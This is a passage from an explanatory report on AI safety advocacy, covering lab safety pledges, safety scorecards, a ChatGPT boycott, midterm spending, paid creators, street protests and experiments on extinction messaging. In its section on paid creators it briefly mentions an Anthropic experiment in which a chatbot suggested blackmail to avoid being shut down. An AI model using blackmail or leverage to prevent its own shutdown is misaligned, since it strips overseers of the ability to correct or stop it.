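Google's case is less clear. Its framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by the older evaluations, and later said Google had done additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update, and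 the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

xAI's embarrassment points to an awkward incentive. A company that names a number risks getting caught, while one that writes "may consider" almost never does. A watchdog that only punishes broken promises will therefore encourage worse ones, unless it is equally hard on companies that promise nothing checkable.

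Companies can also change a promise before they break it, and people then disagree about whether the change was for the worse. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. Anthropic instead published a separate, much thinner document to comply with the California law shortly before it took effect, and left its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thin document because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

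*The OpenAI Files* (2025) sorts hundreds of sources on OpenAI under four headings: the company's restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The Midas Project compiled it with the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies. One entry covers OpenAI's plan to remove its cap on investors' profits. The company had limited them to 100 times the investors' stake so that the proceeds would go to humanity if it ever built AI able to do all human work. Altman gave the company's reason for the change in May 2025, a month before the site appeared. He said the cap made sense when one lab might dominate the field, but not when many were competing.

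OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, so the site did not prevent what it mainly warned about, but it did give reporters a searchable archive. Its authors are open opponents, and The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the press release for the launch, accuses Altman of repeatedly lying to board members. The archive is best read as one side's case and checked against the sources it links to.

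### Anthropic's C-plus

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence of this kind. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the results.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's C-plus was 0.04 points short of a B-minus, which starts at 2.7 on the usual American scale. The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework, solid tests for dangerous abilities and unusual openness about the instructions it gives its models. It criticized the company's vague danger thresholds,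 its military work and its retreat from the promise to pause, and wants that retreat reversed. Existential safety was the industry's weakest area, and no company scored above a C-minus in it.

Nobody outside the institute can reproduce the 2.66, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel also leans toward caution about AI. Several members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, where Calvin works. The institute that publishes the grades also organised the call for a ban.

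The grades may still be right. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first, but Wang and colleagues put OpenAI slightly ahead, so the ranking depends partly on what a scorecard measures.

Mistral came last with an F. It told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls. Mistral also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a fair objection to some of the criteria, but it does not explain why Mistral, which promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, has not published a full one, as the institute recommends.

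Five of the nine companies filled in the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, considers this progress because hardly any were interested at first, and says the index already affects discussions inside the companies. He may be right, but the index reports that, despite bad grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### QuitGPT

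Boycotts of AI companies have been rare. The best known, QuitGPT, asks people to stop using ChatGPT, and it was not originally about safety commitments. By 17 February 2026, its organisers were promising on their website to send a signal to "ICE enablers" (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency) and to make chief executives think twice before getting close to Trump. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in late February gave the campaign a much bigger audience. OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified military network just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and most coverage linked the boycott to this deal.

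The ChatGPT boycott campaign claimed fast-rising numbers. Caswell's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) reported the first big figure in February. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reported that the campaign was claiming 1.5 million by 2 March, and FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* soon reported 2.5 million.

These figures include anyone who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. A person could share a post and keep using ChatGPT, but Caswell's headline described them all as users who were leaving. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

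Independent evidence shows a real reaction. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on 28 February compared with the day before, against a typical daily change of 9%, according to Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. That is about four times as many uninstalls, but without the starting number nobody can tell how many people were involved. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51%.

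ChatGPT was also losing market share before anyone organised against it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, and considers the boycott negligible to OpenAI's business. The only later figures are second-hand. FeedBagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum* includes a summary saying that uninstalls were 132% higher in April than a year earlier, and 413% higher in May. That would suggest the reaction lasted longer than a weekend, but a larger user base produces more uninstalls anyway, and many people will have left for a rival they preferred.

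OpenAI made some concessions. Altman admitted that "We shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and eWEEK's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott was one of several pressures on him that week, so it deserves at most part of the credit. It also had a limitation for people who want AI development to slow down, because many of those who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, and their subscriptions now help pay for Anthropic's next model.

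### Both sides' money in the 2026 midterms

Campaigners with enough money can try to influence who gets elected. In the United States they usually do this through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, so their spending is easier to check than a boycott's membership.

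Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million in early 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI, which NOTUS describes as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Such a gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigning.

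The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published in the days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
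| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that presents itself as the check on industry money spent more than the industry side. Musk spent far more than either side, at more than $445 million. Leading the Future was not the only industry group, as Particle News lists a further $45 million from Meta for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project.

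The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave a lot of its money to candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. The most important race was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running. Sledge found from federal filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, a little less than the table implies. Bores lost, even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

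Leading the Future won but lost further support from two donors. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The Intercept the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

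Neither network's spending reliably won it allies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. It also spent over $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Public First supported several losing Republicans, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, but it also helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

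Voters can't fully trace either side's money. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election money, complained to the commission that two of Leading the Future's committees had put over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, which concealed who finally received it (Birnbaum, Bloomberg, 2026). Public First's network includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors (Citation Needed, *Public First*). The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

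Very little of this spending informed anyone about AI. Particle News reports that both sides' primary ads mostly omitted AI and focused on immigration, Trump and health care. A voter could see dozens of them without learning that AI companies or their critics had paid for them. The real audience was probably other politicians, who could see what might happen to them if they wrote a law like Bores's.

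### Paying online creators

Payments to online creators put the AI message itself in front of the public, and again both sides use them.

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, hired a marketing agency that offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in Wired after the agency tried to recruit her. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints parts of her article. The creators, many of them women who post about family life to left-leaning audiences, were supposed to mention how important it is for America to beat China in AI. One suggested script warned that China might get "personal data from me and my kids". Two creators labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser.

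AI companies also pay creators to promote products rather than policies. These deals pay up to $600,000 per creator, according to Plunkett (2026) in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*.

Safety groups began paying creators because their own channels reached very few people. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports these figures, and also that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 content projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of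 their output to AI's effects on society.

Viewers need to know who paid for a video and whether it is accurate, whichever side it comes from. The Build American AI posts are labeled "advertisement" without naming the sponsor, so viewers can't tell what interest the sponsor has. The safety side's problem is more often exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, so he found another detail in Anthropic's paper, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and got 10 million views. The word had some basis in the paper, but people who saw only the title could easily have thought a chatbot had killed someone.

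Creators paid by a campaign don't always agree with it. Hank Green, who runs SciShow and took ControlAI's money for the episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

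## How street protests are staged and reported

Joining a protest takes more effort than signing a letter or watching a video, and far fewer people do it. The largest of the San Francisco marches described here drew only about 400 people, even by the highest count. Most people learn about these protests from the news, and reporters sometimes mix up the groups that organize them.

### Three groups with similar names

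PauseAI is the oldest of the groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in May 2023 and took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of that March. The institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's *FAQ* calls for an international treaty to stop companies from developing more powerful general-purpose models until researchers know how to make them safe. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

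Stop AI grew out of a dispute over that rule. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, belonged to PauseAI until they pushed for civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, says she kicked them out. Stop AI's proposal calls for governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. The group's members sit in front of company doors and accept arrest. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* describes one such protest in February 2025, where police arrested three people for trespassing.

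Stop the AI Race is a separate group led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, who organises marches on AI companies' offices.

| Group | Main demand | Addressed to | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause on more powerful general models | Governments | Legal protest and lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Governments | Civil disobedience |
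| Stop the AI Race | A promise to pause if all the other major labs do | Chief executives | Marches |

Reporters often call all of them "anti-AI", as Goldman did. When the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI members complained about the label. One wrote that the group opposes artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people), and that this was "COMPLETELY different". Transformer updated the guide to clarify that the groups don't all oppose all AI. Someone who likes using ChatGPT could support a pause on stronger models and still feel unwelcome at an "anti-AI" march.

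### What a conditional pause would do

Stop the AI Race wants the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

The condition is there because a lab that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while the danger stays much the same. Each lab therefore keeps going, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. A conditional promise removes the fear of stopping alone because it binds a lab only when the others stop too.

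The promise would not start a pause by itself, though. If every lab made it and they all carried on, none would have broken its word. Someone would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped.

Anthropic has come fairly close to agreeing. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). The institute wrote that if developers could verify one another's pauses, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" when the others did. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) objects that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said even less. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January 2026, he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express (2026).

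Some people who fear AI think it is too easy for a lab to promise to stop if all the others do, because the labs will never all stop unless governments make them. They are probably right about the labs. But a public promise from every lab would make it harder for any of them to lobby against a treaty later, and a lab that refused would have to explain why it wouldn't stop even if everyone else did.

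### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Trazzi first made this demand during a hunger strike. On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Trazzi began his strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Morgan (2026), who interviewed him for UnHerd, reported that neither company responded.

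The two men made different demands. Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, asked Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI regardless of what anyone else did. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did. Thubron (2025) reported the demands separately in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, but the San Francisco Standard wrote that both men wanted a halt if other companies paused. Trazzi's opening statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, made the demands harder to tell apart. In it he called on the company's staff "to do everything in their power to stop the race", which sounds much like Reichstadter's appeal.

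Some people in the AI safety community thought the strikes would do more harm than good. One critic argued online that a hunger strike works only if the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that no AI company would give in to a few outsiders. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, worried about popular campaigning more broadly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes him as writing that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Safety advocates have done much of their work from jobs in labs, government and think tanks, where they need colleagues to take them seriously.

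Trazzi replied to the online critic that he had not painted Hassabis as a villain, and that his request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety. He thought the strike was working because journalists were calling and employees of Google and DeepMind had stopped to offer support. He told Transformer that he had once attended a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

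He was right about the attention. Several technology outlets covered the strikes, and the culture magazine Dazed ran a sympathetic interview with him on day four. But Leicht was worried about what sort of attention the field would get, and press coverage alone doesn't settle that. Nobody seems to have measured whether the strikes made people take AI risk more or less seriously.

### The marches of March and July 2026

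On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI. Trazzi had expected about 140. He mentioned in his notice for the march that Anthropic had just removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the protest was partly a response to that change. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported the demand correctly, with a subheading that said it was for a conditional pause, "not a complete halt".

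A few weeks earlier, PauseAI had organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes the crowd setting off from OpenAI's offices and briefly stopping traffic near King's Cross, while diners in a burger restaurant gaped.

The second San Francisco march, on Saturday 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express, Hindustan Times and a local photo essay by Hunter (2026), *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, gave readers rather different impressions of it. The Hindustan Times article, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, relied on the San Francisco Chronicle.

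| Account | Size of the crowd | What the march was about |
|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | "Over 200" | Regulating AI and halting it at its current level |
| Financial Express | "About 400" | Mainly job losses, with rents, existential risk and the environment |
| Hunter | "Hundreds" | A race between a handful of companies |
| Sloan | "Low hundreds" | The conditional pause |

None of them explains how anyone counted. "Hundreds" fits both of the other figures, and "over 200" technically fits 400. But the difference matters for judging the movement's growth. If 400 people came, turnout had doubled since March. If only a little over 200 came, it had barely grown in those four months, even though Trazzi had brought together 13 groups.

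The organisers' demand does not mention jobs, rents or regulation. Financial Express quoted it accurately near the top, but then wrote that the marchers wanted companies to "restrict all new AI model training", which leaves out the demand's condition. The article opened with job losses and ended with more than 120,000 layoffs in the technology industry. Someone who skimmed it might think rehiring workers would satisfy the marchers.

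Hindustan Times called the group an "anti A.I. movement" and wrote that it wanted to stop development of "trading models", presumably a mistake for "training models". But the article later gave a good summary of Trazzi's wider goal, an international pause that would include China and leave existing systems in use.

The other causes that reporters described were present at the march. The blogger Scott Alexander had warned people in AI safety circles that about half the marchers would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Some marchers carried signs reading "Stop slop" and "Survival over profits". A reporter who asked people why they had come would have heard about rents and jobs. The mistake was to treat those answers as the march's demand. Trazzi had accepted the risk of this confusion when he built a coalition, since a march limited to people who cared about the conditional pause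 would have been much smaller. The coalition might also have lost him some supporters. Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, and came because this one had an objective that companies could meet.

Accounts also differed on the mood of the march. Financial Express, again citing the Chronicle, described Trazzi leading chants of expletives against Sam Altman and Amodei. Sloan found the march "goofy and polite" and enjoyed the marching band. Both descriptions could easily be accurate, since the event lasted an afternoon.

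### From City Hall to Anthropic's stock market debut

The protests after July had a wider mix of organisers and demands. On 10 August, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until 13 of them were removed. The word "Storming" in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, suggests an assault, although the article's summary calls the action an occupation.

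Stop the AI Race marched again on Thursday 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. This time the organisers wanted San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had asked for government intervention and Washington had not answered. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported a crowd of "dozens", far fewer than in July, even though AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. Trazzi had given less than two days' notice and the march began at 9 a.m. on a workday, so the low turnout is weak evidence of how many people were worried.

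A different organiser, Irreplaceable, ran the "Freeze AI Now" rallies of 20 October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched it in August. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Their signs included "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A Stop the AI Race organiser also spoke there, so a reporter could easily mistake the two campaigns for one.

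Several groups protested around Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. Two days earlier, Stop AI members sang outside the company's headquarters about the loss of privacy, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On the day of the debut, Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined a rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Stop AI members later blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people.

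International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports more than 100 protesters. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, puts the number at about three dozen by 11 o'clock. The figures may differ because the crowd grew, and the second is more useful because it comes with a time. UA.News also reports that about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, with flags against tech oligarchs, immigration enforcement and war.

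The protesters at the San Francisco rally were closer to Anthropic's position than the pictures suggested. In its prospectus for investors, the company had conceded that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would not be safe. The protesters did not trust any company to supervise that work, and wanted a ban.

By then, the OpenAI shares Coxon still owned had complicated his role as a messenger. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained why he kept them: "I like money, bro." After several days of ridicule he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP interview. The episode does not affect his argument about self-improving AI, but it gave people who disliked that argument something easier to discuss.

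### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man soon afterwards, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Authorities allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman and had written about AI's danger to humanity, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). When he appeared in court in July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more information came out about his mental state, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

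Some coverage quickly tied the suspect to peaceful campaigners. In an update on 12 April, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him "likely a Pause AI follower". A second update that day put PauseAI's denial at the top, but anyone who had already read the page would have missed it. Fortune's headline on an Associated Press report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, called him an "AI doomer", a label that critics also use for academics who worry about extinction. OPB published a very similar report under a headline about the criminal charge. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) made no direct link, but mentioned that groups trying to stop AI regularly protest outside OpenAI. This was true, but including it in a story about a firebombing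 could make the protests look like a step towards violence.

PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The group wrote that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended no events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

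Stop AI was already under suspicion because Kirchner had allegedly hit another of its leaders during an argument the previous November and talked of abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and alerted the authorities, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to murder people, while Morgan reports that Stop AI members knew of no specific threat. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April.

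Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". Her argument doesn't depend on whether the suspect was a member, so PauseAI's 34 messages don't refute it. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, part of the same movement, parted ways with a new director of public engagement after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

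But her argument is hard to limit to the protesters. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and few people have done more to publicise the danger. If the warning radicalises people, the heads of the labs share the responsibility. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. PauseAI likewise argues that peaceful groups give frightened people something better to do. That is plausible but untested, and if the allegations are true, it did not work in this case.

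### Does disruptive protest help or harm a cause?

In one set of three experiments, tactics such as blocking traffic and using inflammatory language reduced support for a cause because people identified less with the movement. PauseAI's FAQ therefore goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that protest backfires unless it is violent.

More recent studies have reported more favorable results for disruptive protest. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, than moderate ones did. The extreme protests lowered support for the activists but not for their cause.

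A British study tested news reports, which are closer to how most people encounter a protest. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years, drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers, and showed them to a fairly representative group of adults. Vandeweerdt reports in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* that the preliminary effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mostly positive.

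Climate protests may be a poor guide to AI protests, however. Most adults had an opinion on climate change long before anyone blocked their road, so they could dislike the protesters without changing their minds. Someone who has never thought about losing control of AI may first encounter the idea through a protester chained to a door. The experts in Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest* also thought the effect of disruption depends on existing public opinion. Of these experts, 69% thought disruption works for issues with high public awareness and support, but only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness and low support. Many people tell pollsters they favour a pause, which puts AI nearer the first group, but they may not feel strongly about it.

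Radicals can also help moderates by making them look reasonable. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports this effect, but says it may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. AI protesters can't rely on the public to make that distinction while their groups have such similar names and reporters call them all "anti-AI".

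The most encouraging precedent for AI protesters is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. A 2023 review examined what AI campaigners could learn from it, based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. Its author disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and from 1999 Europe approved no new GM crops for several years. The author found no marches of tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as occupying the offices of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes.

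That part of the GM story applies to AI too, since a few hundred people in San Francisco have made news as far away as India. Other parts of it don't apply, because the GM campaigners had Green parties in several governments and a single European country could ban a crop. A country that paused frontier AI alone would face the same problem as a lab that did. Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients without customers missing them, whereas hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week. A pause on new models would still let them keep the existing ones. The review described the AI industry's fairly modest lobbying as encouraging, but after the 2026 midterms the industry's political spending could not be called modest.

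It is also unclear how much the protesters achieved by themselves. Opposition to GM food rose in the same years as the panic over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which was logically connected to GM crops. Campaigners were ready to use the alarm when it came. Stop the AI Race tried to do the same after Coxon's resignation, and dozens of people attended its protest on a Thursday morning.

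## What experiments show about messages on AI risk

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some think nothing else conveys the stakes, while others think it makes people stop listening or draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Researchers have tested both objections on real audiences, although some of the tests provide much weaker evidence than others.

### Three ways to test a message

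In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, usually with a control group that sees none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and prior worry about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message is the likely cause.

In a focus group, a moderator plays a message to a small group and listens to what they say about it. This is a good way to find out why a phrase annoys people, but there is no control group, participants influence one another, and there are too few of them to show how a whole country would react.

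In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after hearing a message. The results can show that their answers changed, but not how they would have answered the second time without the message. If they chose to hear it, they may also be easier to persuade than most people.

Even a good randomised experiment is artificial. Researchers pay participants to read something they might have scrolled past at home, and usually question them minutes later, before they have had a chance to hear anyone dispute it.

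### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The charge that warnings about future AI catastrophe distract from AI's present risks became common in 2023. The essay *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the charge, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* and also complained that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics who depend on industry money.

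*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments that tested the charge between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Participants in the three message groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, a second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

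Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
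| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some "effects" by luck. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table were statistically significant: the two increases in the top row and the 0.18 increase below them. So the extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and if anything slightly more worried about present harms.

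The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction charge, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Based on a calculation from the published figures, Study 3's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they saw. They thought both kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they happened.

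### What editors, funders and lawmakers might still neglect

These experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

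However, a participant using a rating scale can give every harm a nine out of ten, while editors, foundations and legislatures have to divide limited space, money and time among harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

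Events in 2023 give a little evidence about how institutions respond to warnings of extinction. After months of headlines about extinction, President Biden's October executive order on AI still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit were on subjects related to extinction.

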